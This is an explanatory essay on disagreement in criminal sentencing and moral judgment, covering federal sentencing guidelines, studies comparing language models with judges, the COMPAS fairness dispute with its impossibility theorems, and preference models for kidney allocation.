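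If a judge's sentencing pattern is stable, a model of that judge could learn it from enough of their sentences. If it depends on the day, no model given only the file and the judge's name can predict it.

Calling all of this "noise" also takes a side. The offender plainly doesn't want the difference between three years and twenty to depend on which judge happens to be free, but the judge who gave three years was expressing a considered view of what the man deserved. The judges may also have disagreed about facts outside the file, such as whether a long sentence would deter other loan sharks. The study did not collect their reasons, so its results don't show how much of the spread was fundamental moral disagreement. Courts have to deal with the spread in any case, because each offender can receive only one sentence.

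### A table with 258 ranges

Marvin Frankel, a federal judge in Manhattan, chaired the group that organised the experiment. He had already called judges' freedom in sentencing "terrifying and intolerable" in a society devoted to the rule of law. Liberals in Congress came to share his concern about equal treatment, and conservatives also thought many judges were too lenient. In 1984 the two sides passed the Sentencing Reform Act, which created a commission to write binding guidelines. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) describes the guidelines, which took effect in November 1987.

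The Federal Sentencing Guidelines are close to an algorithm. The judge adds up points for the crime to get an offence level from 1 to 43, and points for past convictions to get one of six criminal history categories. The judge then looks up the level and category in a table of 43 × 6 = 258 boxes, each containing a range of months. For most prison terms, the top of the range can be at most 25% above the bottom.

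Suppose a man robs a bank of $10,000 without a weapon or a threat to kill anyone, and pleads guilty early. He has recently served two other sentences, one of two years and one of 90 days. Under the edition of the *Guidelines Manual* in force since November 2025, the calculation runs:

| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Robbery | 20 |
| The money belonged to a bank | +2 |
| He accepts responsibility and pleads guilty early | −3 |
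| **Offence level** | **19** |
| Earlier sentence of two years | 3 |
| Earlier sentence of 90 days | 2 |
| **Criminal history: 5 points** | **Category III** |

The box for level 19 and category III gives 37 to 46 months. In 1974 the judges' sentences for a young bank robber ranged from five to 18 years. The figures are not directly comparable, because the robber faced further robbery charges and could hope for parole, which the 1984 Act abolished. But the nine-month range is still far narrower than the 13-year one.

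The table's result still depends on people's decisions. The prosecutor normally has to request the third point off for an early plea. Without that point off, the man is at level 20, and his range rises to 41 to 51 months. Anderson and colleagues give a starker example, in which one prosecutor charges a defendant with a crime that carries a minimum of ten years and another charges the same defendant in a way that leads to five. Even if the judge does the sum correctly, the sentence will then depend on which prosecutor brought the charge.

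The choice to add two levels for robbing a bank, instead of one or four, also can't be justified by arithmetic. The Commission started with data from about 10,000 past cases and then adjusted the results. The numbers are therefore based partly on averages of sentences from judges who disagreed with one another, and partly on what the Commission and Congress thought those judges should have done.

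### Differences between judges before and after Booker

Once the Guidelines were in force, no one could repeat the 1974 experiment from court records alone, because each offender has only one sentence. Anderson and colleagues relied on the fact that many districts assign cases to judges at random. Over many cases, two judges in the same courthouse should receive a similar mix of offenders, so a lasting difference between their average sentences probably comes from the judges.

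In 1986–87, before the Guidelines, the expected difference between two typical judges was about 17% of the average sentence, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93 it was about 11%, or 3.9 months. The difference in months fell less than the percentage because sentences had become longer. Congress was also introducing high minimum sentences for many crimes in these years, so the table may not be the only cause of the decline.

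In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because they let judges raise a sentence based on facts that no jury had found. The Court remedied this by making the Guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate and consider the range, but they can sentence outside it.

The Sentencing Commission later compared judges within 30 cities in *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019). It measured how far, on average, each judge's sentences were from the bottom of the recommended range, and concluded that in most of the cities sentence length had come to depend more on the judge. *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, from TRAC, a data centre at Syracuse University, covers 873 judges and 301,326 defendants between 2016 and 2020. In half of the 159 courthouses, the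 median sentences of the harshest and mildest judges were at least 16 months apart.

Among twelve of the largest big-city courthouses, the gap was widest in Philadelphia, which had 23 judges. The mildest judge's median sentence was zero, meaning that at least half of this judge's defendants avoided prison, while the harshest judge's was 64 months. In Miami, with 12 judges, the medians ranged from 21 to 37 months. Comparing these figures with the 3.9 months from 1988–93 does not measure Booker's effect, because Anderson and colleagues compare two typical judges, while TRAC compares the two most extreme, who tend to be further apart in a large courthouse whatever the rules are. TRAC also warns that courts do not always assign cases at random.

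A more basic limit of all three studies is that they compare averages or medians, which reveals only level noise. Suppose two judges each give half their offenders one year and the other half three years. Their averages are identical even if they disagree about every offender. The "perfect agreement" that TRAC reports in seven courthouses means only that the judges there had the same median. Level noise was the smaller part of the problem in the Second Circuit, so the fall after 1987 and the rise after 2005 may be poor guides to how often two judges would agree about the same person.

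The Commission has since simplified its procedure. Until 2025, a judge calculated the range, considered whether any listed ground for a "departure" from it applied, and then weighed the broader purposes of sentencing that Congress set out. Amendments that took effect in November 2025 removed most of the listed departures. Judges may still consider the same facts, but now as part of the final weighing, for which the Guidelines assign no points.

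### Whether the table treats unlike cases alike

A table can produce equal sentences by ignoring facts that should make them differ. Two bank robbers could both come out at level 19 and category III, even though one stole to pay for his daughter's operation and returned half the money the next day, while the other spent it all on a car. A strict reading of the table puts them in the same box.

Anderson and colleagues use "disparity" only for variation that comes from who makes the decision, and they deliberately leave aside whether a sentence is proportionate to the crime. Under this definition, a law that gave every offender exactly five years would produce no disparity. A fall in disparity from 17% to 11% is therefore compatible with what they call "unwarranted uniformity", which they do not claim to have ruled out.

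Stephen Trott came to see the table that way. As a senior Justice Department official in 1987, he urged the Commission to leave judges little discretion. By 1994 he was a judge, and wrote that experience had persuaded him that "the cure is worse than the disease". TRAC likewise holds that no rule can replace a judge's consideration of everything in a particular case.

The usual reply is that judges who are free to recognise relevant differences may not recognise the same ones, so the same freedom lets them treat like cases differently. The 1974 judges had all the freedom that Trott could want. Some would have ignored the dealer's addiction, a few would have treated it as a reason for mercy, and one would have treated it as a reason for a longer sentence. If two addicts had come before different judges, the difference between their sentences would have come from the judges, not from any difference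 between the men.

The reply works well against unlimited discretion, but it does not show that the table includes the right facts. Suppose nearly all judges would give the father a shorter sentence than the man with the car. Their agreement would be good evidence that the table has left something out, and the Commission could add a line for motive. Facts that judges read in opposite directions, such as addiction, are harder to handle. The Commission has to assign addiction a number of points, even if that number is zero, and any number will overrule some of the judges. The Guidelines thus apply what Robinson calls a moral solution, a single principle that largely disregards who believes what, although the Commission based them partly on past sentences.

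It would be possible to keep adding lines until the table covered every fact that any judge had ever cited. It would then be very long, and the rules already require considerable expertise to apply. That is a limit on codifying sentencing in a form that people can use. It does not prevent a program from computing a sentence from thousands of features, which is one reason why people have turned to language models. (Courts also use scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but a prediction of that kind is not a sentence.)

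### Language models on the bench

A language model can read a whole presentence report, so a commission does not have to decide in advance which facts carry points. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The researchers take this as a sign of greater accuracy, though they accept that nobody knows the correct sentence.

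Closeness to the average is weak evidence of accuracy. In Case 1 of the 1974 study, the average prison term was about ten and a half years. A program that printed "ten and a half years" without using the case file would have been closer to the average than any of the 45 judges. The average is a sensible target if the judges' errors cancel out, but if most of them err in the same direction, a program that matches the average repeats their error.

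Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran used the law as their benchmark instead. In *Judge AI* (2025), they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that two legal scholars, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, had first run on 31 federal judges. The case was a simulated appeal over war crimes. It had four versions, which differed in whether they portrayed the defendant more or less sympathetically and whether the lower court had followed precedent.

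Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved much like the model. Posner and Saran reworded their instructions but could not get GPT-4o to decide more like the judges. They call the model a "formalist" judge, one that follows the legal rule and disregards everything else.

The two researchers then tested newer models in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), using a more ordinary dispute that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had put to 61 federal judges. Two people have a car accident, and the judge must decide which state's law applies. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French news report on the paper, describes the two legal tests. Wyoming has a rule that the law of the place where the accident happened applies. South Dakota has a looser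 standard, under which judges apply the law of the state most closely connected with the dispute, which in the experiment should be the state where both parties live. So if two people from Kansas crash in Nebraska, a Wyoming judge should apply Nebraska law and a South Dakota judge should apply Kansas law. The researchers also varied the location of the accident and which party seemed more sympathetic.

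Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech report on the same paper, gives the share of decisions that followed the law:

| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

The judges did about as well as a coin toss. The models also differed considerably from one another. A court that handed such cases to a program would still have to choose the program, and in some cases that choice would decide the outcome. Unlike in a lottery of judges, the court could make that choice once for everyone.

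### Error or something the law left out

Whether the models judged better or only more strictly is debatable. A *Washington Post* column, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that the first experiment reveals the judges' fallibility, their superior wisdom, or perhaps both. According to Computertrends, Posner and Saran regard the judges' apparent weakness as a strength, since people can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner pointed to the similarity between the model and the students and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

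The comparison with students is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems. Students lack experience of courts, clients and the effects of their decisions, and any of these gaps could make them unfit to be judges even if they are right to ignore a defendant's charm. But defending the judges requires some evidence that they depart from the law when following it would do harm.

In the war crimes case, a sympathetic portrait of the defendant made the judges kinder on the whole, so its effect was either a shared bias or a shared value rather than noise. An appeal court has to decide whether the lower court applied the law correctly, and the defendant's personality looks irrelevant to that. Someone who thinks justice should always leave room for mercy may reply that the judges were right to consider it. The experiment can't settle this, because it takes the law as given.

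The judges' departures from the law are harder to excuse in the car accident case. Computertrends reports that they did not favour the more sympathetic party, so sympathy does not explain the departures. Discretion could, because a standard like South Dakota's lets judges weigh different considerations, but then they should have followed Wyoming's firm rule much more often. They followed it somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 61 judges, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Still, Posner said in his lecture that some of the judges made factual or legal mistakes, so the models probably removed some error in this case.

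But a perfect score depends on which answers are counted as correct. For South Dakota, Klerman and Spamann had to assume how a court ought to apply the standard, and a judge who read it differently would count as wrong. Pruss and Allen (2025) argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that this difficulty arises throughout the law, because deciding whether a legal term covers a case is partly a decision about what the law should do. A sign that bans vehicles from a park clearly excludes cars, but whether it excludes an ambulance or a pram depends on what harm the ban is meant to prevent. In 2022 a federal judge in Florida struck down a rule that required masks on public transport, in part because she took "sanitation" to mean cleaning things and not keeping them clean. Some scholars analysed the same word and came to the opposite conclusion. Even a model that answered such a question the same way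 every time would be choosing between two readings that the text allows.

Training data, rather than fidelity to the law, may explain why sympathy doesn't affect the models' decisions. Posner suggests that the models learn from the "official story" in judges' published opinions, where judges give legal reasons and leave out whatever else moved them. A model trained on such texts has seen few examples of judges admitting to mercy, so its decisions don't reflect a considered rejection of mercy.

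Showing the judges the result would be one way to tell an error from a value. If a judge in the war crimes case learned that the defendant's portrait had swayed her, she might say that it should have made no difference. The model would then have corrected what she herself considers a mistake. If she defended her decision, the model would have left out something she thinks a judge should consider, and other judges could argue with her about whether she is right.

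## Two fairness verdicts on the same risk scores

People can also study the same records and disagree about whether a program is fair. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica and the software company Northpointe analysed the scores that Northpointe's program had given to defendants in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that its scores were equally reliable for Black and white defendants, and both could support their conclusions with simple arithmetic.

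The program, COMPAS, estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most defendants answer a questionnaire when they arrive at the jail, and the program turns their answers into a score from 1 to 10. Broward County mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial. Some courts also used them in sentencing, and The Washington Post (2016) reported that Wisconsin's Supreme Court had recently upheld this use.

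According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 and searched public records to see who was arrested for a new offence within two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
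| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they were arrested again and found that the program's error rates differed by race. Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 had a higher score, a false positive rate of 45%. The rate for white defendants was 23%. Among defendants who did have a new arrest, the false negative rate, or the share with a low score, was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants.

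Northpointe grouped people by their scores. Among defendants with a higher score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest, by ProPublica's own counts. This percentage is called the predictive value of a higher score. If it is the same for both groups, the scores have predictive parity, and a judge can read a higher score the same way whatever the defendant's race. Other critics of ProPublica checked calibration, which requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed that COMPAS came close to meeting both standards and that its error rates differed widely between the groups.

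### How equal predictive values produce unequal errors

A short formula connects the two sides' measures. For any group, let:

- p be the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend;
- TPR be the true positive rate, the share of reoffenders who have a high score;
- PPV be the positive predictive value, the share of people with a high score who reoffend;
- FPR be the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders who have a high score.

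In a group of N people, Np reoffend, and Np × TPR of them have a high score. These correct warnings are a fraction PPV of all the high scores. The false alarms are the remaining fraction, 1 − PPV, so there are Np × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV of them. Dividing by the N(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B have 100 people each, with 50 reoffenders in A and 20 in B. The score works equally well in both groups by Northpointe's measure, with a PPV of 0.6. It also catches the same share of reoffenders in each, with a TPR of 0.6.

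| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders with a high score | 30 of 50 | 12 of 20 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high score | 20 of 50 | 8 of 80 |
| Predictive value of a high score | 30/50 = 60% | 12/20 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 20/50 = 40% | 8/80 = 10% |

The formula gives the same rates: 50/50 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.4 for group A and 20/80 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.1 for group B. In both groups, two in five high scores are false alarms, but group A has more reoffenders and therefore more high scores, so it has more false alarms. These also fall on fewer people, because only 50 members of group A do not reoffend, compared with 80 in group B. As a result, a person who does not reoffend is four times as likely to get a high score in group A as in group B.

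In Broward County the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. That difference alone would have made the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because the program flagged a larger share of the Black reoffenders. Longer criminal records do not fully explain the gap. Among people with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of a higher score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

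### What the impossibility results rule out

Chouldechova concluded from the formula that a score with equal predictive values cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates when the base rates differ. The formula allows one exception, when a high score is never wrong, because PPV is then 1 and the false positive rate is zero in both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They set three conditions:

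- Calibration within groups: of the people with a score of 0.7, 70% should reoffend, and likewise for every other score, in each group.
- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend should also have the same average score in both groups.

They showed that no method of scoring can meet all three unless the base rates are equal or the data allow perfect prediction. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a short way to see why. Call the average score of reoffenders m₁ and that of everyone else m₀. The balance conditions make m₁ and m₀ the same in both groups, and calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. So for groups A and B:

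p_A = p_A × m₁ + (1 − p_A) × m₀

p_B = p_B × m₁ + (1 − p_B) × m₀

Subtracting one line from the other gives p_A − p_B = (p_A − p_B)(m₁ − m₀). If the base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must be 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every reoffender must then score exactly 1 and everyone else exactly 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, both sides are zero and the equation holds for any m₁ and m₀. Giving everyone the base rate as their score would then meet all three conditions, but the scores would not distinguish between people.

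ProPublica's article on these results, *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, is only partly right to trace the bias to the test's design. The designer can choose which condition to violate, but Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the theorem holds however someone arrives at the scores. The fifty judges who sentenced from the same files would have faced the same conflict if they had estimated each offender's risk instead. The conflict also predates modern software. According to Matsui Smola and Smola, researchers studying educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s had already found that several definitions of fairness could not all hold at once.

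Anyone with the table can therefore compute both verdicts on COMPAS. The verdicts are two different functions of the same data because each side gave the question "Is it fair?" a different exact meaning.

### Which error matters more

Part of the dispute is about how bad each kind of mistake is. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone with a low score one penalty and everyone with a high score a longer one. Among people who would not reoffend, the groups' average penalties differ by the gap between the two penalties multiplied by the gap between the groups' false positive rates. Suppose the penalties are 6 and 18 months. With ProPublica's rates, Black defendants who would have had no new arrest would serve 12 × (0.449 − 0.235), or about 2.6 months, longer on average than white defendants who would have had none.

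The same error rates matter differently if a high score leads to help. Chouldechova mentions the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, a score used in the federal courts that is meant to guide efforts to reduce a person's risk. A false alarm may then bring someone support he did not need, while a reoffender wrongly scored as low risk goes without support that might have kept him out of prison. ProPublica's objection to false alarms would be much weaker, and the false negative rates would deserve more attention.

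Someone also has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed reoffender. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. At 2.6, a court minimizing total cost should treat anyone with a risk above 1/(1 + 2.6), or 28%, as high risk. At 15, the cutoff falls to 1/16, or about 6%. On ProPublica's counts, 31% of defendants with low scores had a new arrest, so the average low-scoring defendant would count as high risk even at the 28% cutoff. A person who thinks it much worse to jail someone needlessly than to release someone who reoffends would reject both cutoffs, and more court records would not show that this person was wrong.

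### Arrests are not offences

Another part of the dispute is factual, because nobody in Broward County observed who reoffended. ProPublica counted new arrests, and Northpointe's own earlier research had counted arrests that led to a charge. Chouldechova warns that many offenders are never caught. According to the FBI figures she cites, American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, the recorded difference in reoffending between the groups will be wrong.

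Suppose 40 people reoffend in each of two groups of 100, and the police arrest 30 of them in one group and 20 in the other. The true base rates are equal, so they don't force a score for reoffending to be unfair to either group. But the recorded base rates are 30% and 20%, so a score perfectly calibrated to arrests will rate the more heavily policed group as riskier. Northpointe's defence, that a higher score means the same for both races, would then hold for arrests but not for reoffending.

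ProPublica also made a mistake in preparing its data that left too many reoffenders in the dataset, as *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) explains. Correcting it lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the predictive values, but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates. Randomly removing half of Group A's 50 reoffenders, for example, would leave 15 with a high score out of 25, which is still 60%. The 20 false alarms among 50 non-reoffenders would also stay the same. But only 15 of the 35 people with a high score would now be reoffenders, so the predictive value would fall from 60% to 43%. In Broward County, the mistake therefore mainly affects the measure that Northpointe relied on, and ProPublica's main finding still holds. The figure of 31% for low-scoring defendants would presumably also fall.

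In Stevenson's terms, the two sides could disagree in belief about how well arrests track crime, and better evidence could in principle settle that. Even then, they could disagree in attitude about false alarms. The published exchange does not establish a fundamental moral disagreement, because Northpointe was defending its own product and may have preferred its measure because the product did well on it. But two disinterested people could take the same positions.

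### Whether one of the measures is the right one

If only one of the measures captures fairness, the impossibility results pose no dilemma, because a program can satisfy that one and ignore the rest. The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that most of the proposed measures, except possibly calibration, are not requirements of fairness. His main example involves people who each hold a coin with a known bias.

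Suppose there are two rooms of 20 people, and each person has a coin. In room A, ten coins have an 80% chance of landing heads and ten have a 20% chance. In room B, the chances are 60% and 40%. A program gives each coin's exact chance of heads as its score and predicts heads whenever the score is above one half. On average, each room will get ten tails. The program will have predicted heads for two of these in room A, a false positive rate of 20%, and for four in room B, a rate of 40%. Yet the program used the best possible information about every coin and did not use the room, so people in room B seem to have no grounds for complaint. The base rates are also equal here, so unequal error rates can arise even in the case that the theorems exempt.

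A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute sets out a reply. Its writers accept that not every fair system needs equal error rates, but argue that Hedden's example does not carry over to most automated decision systems in use, where such measures may still be necessary. One difference is that a coin's label gives the chance for that particular coin, whereas COMPAS estimates a person's risk from a questionnaire, and the answers may be a better guide for some people than for others. If the questions miss what keeps many Black defendants out of trouble, those defendants, unlike the coin holders, can complain that their scores overstate their risk.

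The reply means that people who defend COMPAS by analogy with the coins must first show that its estimates are good enough for the analogy to hold. It does not show that equal error rates are always required, and the coin example is still a good reason to doubt that they are.

Calibration cannot be sufficient for fairness, because a program could give everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B a score of 0.2. Those scores would be perfectly calibrated if they matched each group's actual rate, yet they would depend only on a person's group. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that calibration is not necessary either. We do not usually think an employer's hiring decisions are unfairly biased just because they lack calibration, and it is difficult to see why a program should be held to a different standard. On this view, it may be acceptable to adjust scores afterwards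 to even out the false positive rates.

The statistician Sharad Goel argues in a talk abstract titled *Measuring Fraud and Fairness* that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is supposed to protect, and that calibration does little to guarantee equitable decisions. He often prefers to estimate risk as accurately as possible and treat people of similar risk alike, though he does not claim that this works everywhere. The coin program takes this approach. But someone still has to choose the outcome whose risk the program estimates, and if that outcome is arrest, an accurate estimate carries over any bias in policing.

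A defendant may also have a complaint that none of these measures covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative from non-comparative complaints. A comparative complaint is that a person has fared worse than others without good reason. A defendant who objects to being jailed for a crime he has not yet committed is making a non-comparative complaint, which equal error rates across races would not answer.

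### How far the conflict can be softened

Penn and Patty (2026) write in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* that institutions now use programs to classify people in criminal justice, hiring, auditing and benefits. In several recent papers, researchers look for ways around the conflict between the two fairness verdicts or measure how severe it has to be.

Penn and Patty note that a group's base rate can change if people respond to incentives. In their model, the designer first adds some randomness to the classifications so that both groups have the same error rates. The designer then changes the rewards or penalties attached to each classification until both groups comply with the rules equally often. Once the base rates match, the groups can have equal error rates and equal predictive values at the same time. However, the same classification may bring a heavier penalty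 in one group than in the other. Penn and Patty compare this with fines that rise with income, which many people accept, but a court would find it much harder to defend giving two defendants with the same score different penalties because of their race. The method also depends on knowing how strongly each group responds to penalties. In some situations it isn't needed, because equal penalties already produce equal behaviour.

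Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, ask how much unfairness must remain. They assume that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group. For yes-or-no outcomes, they prove:

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share

Imbalance measures how far scores differ between groups among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration measures how far outcomes differ between groups among people with the same score. Both are weighted sums. The right-hand side, which Elzayn and Goldin call the "total unfairness budget", is the score's average squared error times the difference between one group's share of the reoffenders and its share of the non-reoffenders.

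In the example of groups A and B, 60% of people with a high score and about 22% of those with a low score reoffend across both groups. Using these rates as the two scores gives a mean squared error of 0.194. Group A contains 50 of the 70 reoffenders and 50 of the 130 non-reoffenders, shares that differ by 0.330. The budget is therefore 0.194 × 0.330, or about 0.064. Unequal false positive rates account for 0.018. The other 0.046 comes from the low scores, since 40% of people with a low score reoffend in group A but only 10% in group B. Predictive parity does not detect this difference because it compares only people with high scores.

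Greater accuracy reduces total unfairness. When Elzayn and Goldin trained models on the COMPAS data, those that used more information about each defendant had smaller errors and less total unfairness. Standard techniques for making models fairer tended to improve one measure while worsening another, and often increased the total because they made the predictions less accurate. The total can be misleading, though, since unfairness in one direction can cancel unfairness in the other. The conflict between the measures can disappear when the outcome is a quantity instead of a yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin show this with an artificial example, so it is unclear how often a real program could benefit.

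Accepting small differences is the most practical way to soften the conflict. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes a study of 18 real datasets in which allowing such differences left many models that were approximately fair by several measures at once. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that scores can nearly meet all three of their fairness conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The two findings are compatible because a gap of a few percentage points may be tolerable in practice but too large to count as "near" in the proof.

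Checking more measures does not avoid the choice. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ at all, a program can pass any finite list of fairness tests of a certain general kind and still fail another. But their definition of a test is broad enough to include comparing averages of a feature that nobody thinks matters morally. Failing one more test therefore need not make a program unfair, and somebody still has to decide which differences matter.

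Suppose someone adjusted the Broward County scores so that Black defendants had the same error rates as white defendants, with 23% false positives and 48% false negatives. Given the base rates in ProPublica's data, the formula then makes the predictive value of a higher score about 70% for Black defendants, compared with 59% for white defendants. A judge who treated equal scores alike would then require a higher risk of reoffending before acting against a Black defendant than against a white one. If the adjustment instead kept both predictive values at 59% and matched only the false positive rates, Chouldechova calculates that the program would miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. The formulas show how large these effects are, but they do not determine whether a court should accept either one or keep the scores as they are.

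## Modelling who should get a kidney

The fairness formulas show the trade-offs of each measure, but people still have to choose one. Researchers who study kidney transplants have tried to build such choices into a formula. They ask people which of two patients should receive a kidney, then look for the numbers in the formula that best reproduce their answers.

The early work concerned kidney exchanges, which serve patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them. Two such pairs can swap donors, and longer cycles are possible. An algorithm searches for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, but several sets may allow the same number. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other patients have type B and donors of type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not both, and either swap allows two transplants, so the number of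 transplants doesn't determine which type B patient should wait.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used the public's views to break such ties. They first asked 100 people online which characteristics should and should not count. Age ranked first, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, though the instructions had given it as an example. Behaviour that affects health ranked second and general health third. The researchers turned these into three either-or attributes: the patient was 30 or 70, had taken one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people then judged all 28 possible pairs of the eight resulting patients. They chose the young, healthy light drinker in 94% of the comparisons that included that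 patient, and the patient with the opposite attributes in 6%.

To turn the choices into scores, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and treats each comparison as a contest. If patient i has score pᵢ and patient j has score pⱼ, then

probability of choosing i over j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most likely. With the top patient's score set at 1, a healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker scored 0.103 and a healthy 70-year-old light drinker scored 0.070. The model predicts that people choosing between these two will pick the younger patient 0.103/(0.103 + 0.070), or about 60%, of the time.

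The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the solutions that reach this number, it picks the one with the highest total score, so it never gives up a transplant to favour a preferred patient. Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. The old and new algorithms both matched about 62% of pairs, but the new one matched the top-scoring patients nearly twice as often as the bottom-scoring ones. Almost all the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order made little difference, so in this use only the ranking mattered. The researchers offered the method as a proof of concept and advised against using their weights in a real exchange.

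These scores describe the group as a whole, so the predicted 60% could mean that everyone wavers between the two patients, or that 60% of people always choose the young drinker and 40% never do. To tell these apart, a researcher has to fit the formula to each person's choices separately.

### One person's weights

Suppose that a woman called Marta cares about youth and about drinking. Each decade by which a patient is younger adds 0.5 to the patient's score, and heavy drinking subtracts 1. Bradley-Terry then takes this form, where s is a patient's total:

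probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

(This is the earlier formula with each p written as exp(s).) Suppose A is a 30-year-old heavy drinker and B is a 60-year-old non-drinker. Patient A gains 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for being younger and loses 1 for drinking, so A leads by 0.5. The probability that Marta chooses A is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 62%.

Paul also subtracts 1 for heavy drinking, but he thinks a patient's age is irrelevant until 65, after which he subtracts 2. Marta's weights misdescribe him badly in some comparisons and perfectly in others:

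| First patient against second | Marta chooses first | Paul chooses first |
|---|---|---|
| 30 against 70, neither drinks | 88% | 88% |
| Heavy drinker of 30 against non-drinker of 60 | 62% | 27% |
| 64 against 66, neither drinks | 52% | 88% |

A survey in which every patient is 30 or 70 could not distinguish Marta from Paul. If they also felt the same about skin cancer, the model would give them identical probabilities on all 28 of Freedman and colleagues' questions. Anna's past choices left similar doubt about her rule. A survey with more ages would show the difference, and a formula with a step at 65 would describe Paul as exactly as the weights describe Marta. His judgment is no harder to compute than hers, but a researcher who assumes that everyone's score changes in a straight line with age will model him incorrectly.

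Some real people reason as Paul does. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public, who chose between patients in three pairs and explained their choices. Ten applied thresholds or used some characteristic in another non-linear way. Several cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. One said that whether one child or two lost a parent, "the suffering is enormous in both situations". After the interviewers mentioned that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, some people counted waiting time only once it reached that range. For others, one characteristic changed the importance of another, so that children mattered only if the patient was young. Most said they weighted the characteristics but couldn't say exactly what the weights were.

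Four people changed an opinion during the interview. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant should not matter, then began to treat them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty or low confidence, and some wanted more information about the patients, which they said might change their answers.

A few clear exceptions would refute the claim that everybody's moral judgment is a weighted sum, so twenty interviews are enough to refute it. But they are a poor guide to how common the exceptions are. Keswani and colleagues stopped recruiting when they judged that they had enough material to answer their question, which is a reasonable way to look for variety but does not produce a representative sample. Even in a random sample, 10 out of 20 would be compatible with a true share between about 30% and 70%. People may also explain a choice differently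 from how they made it. In many of these interviews, participants confused the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as a policy.

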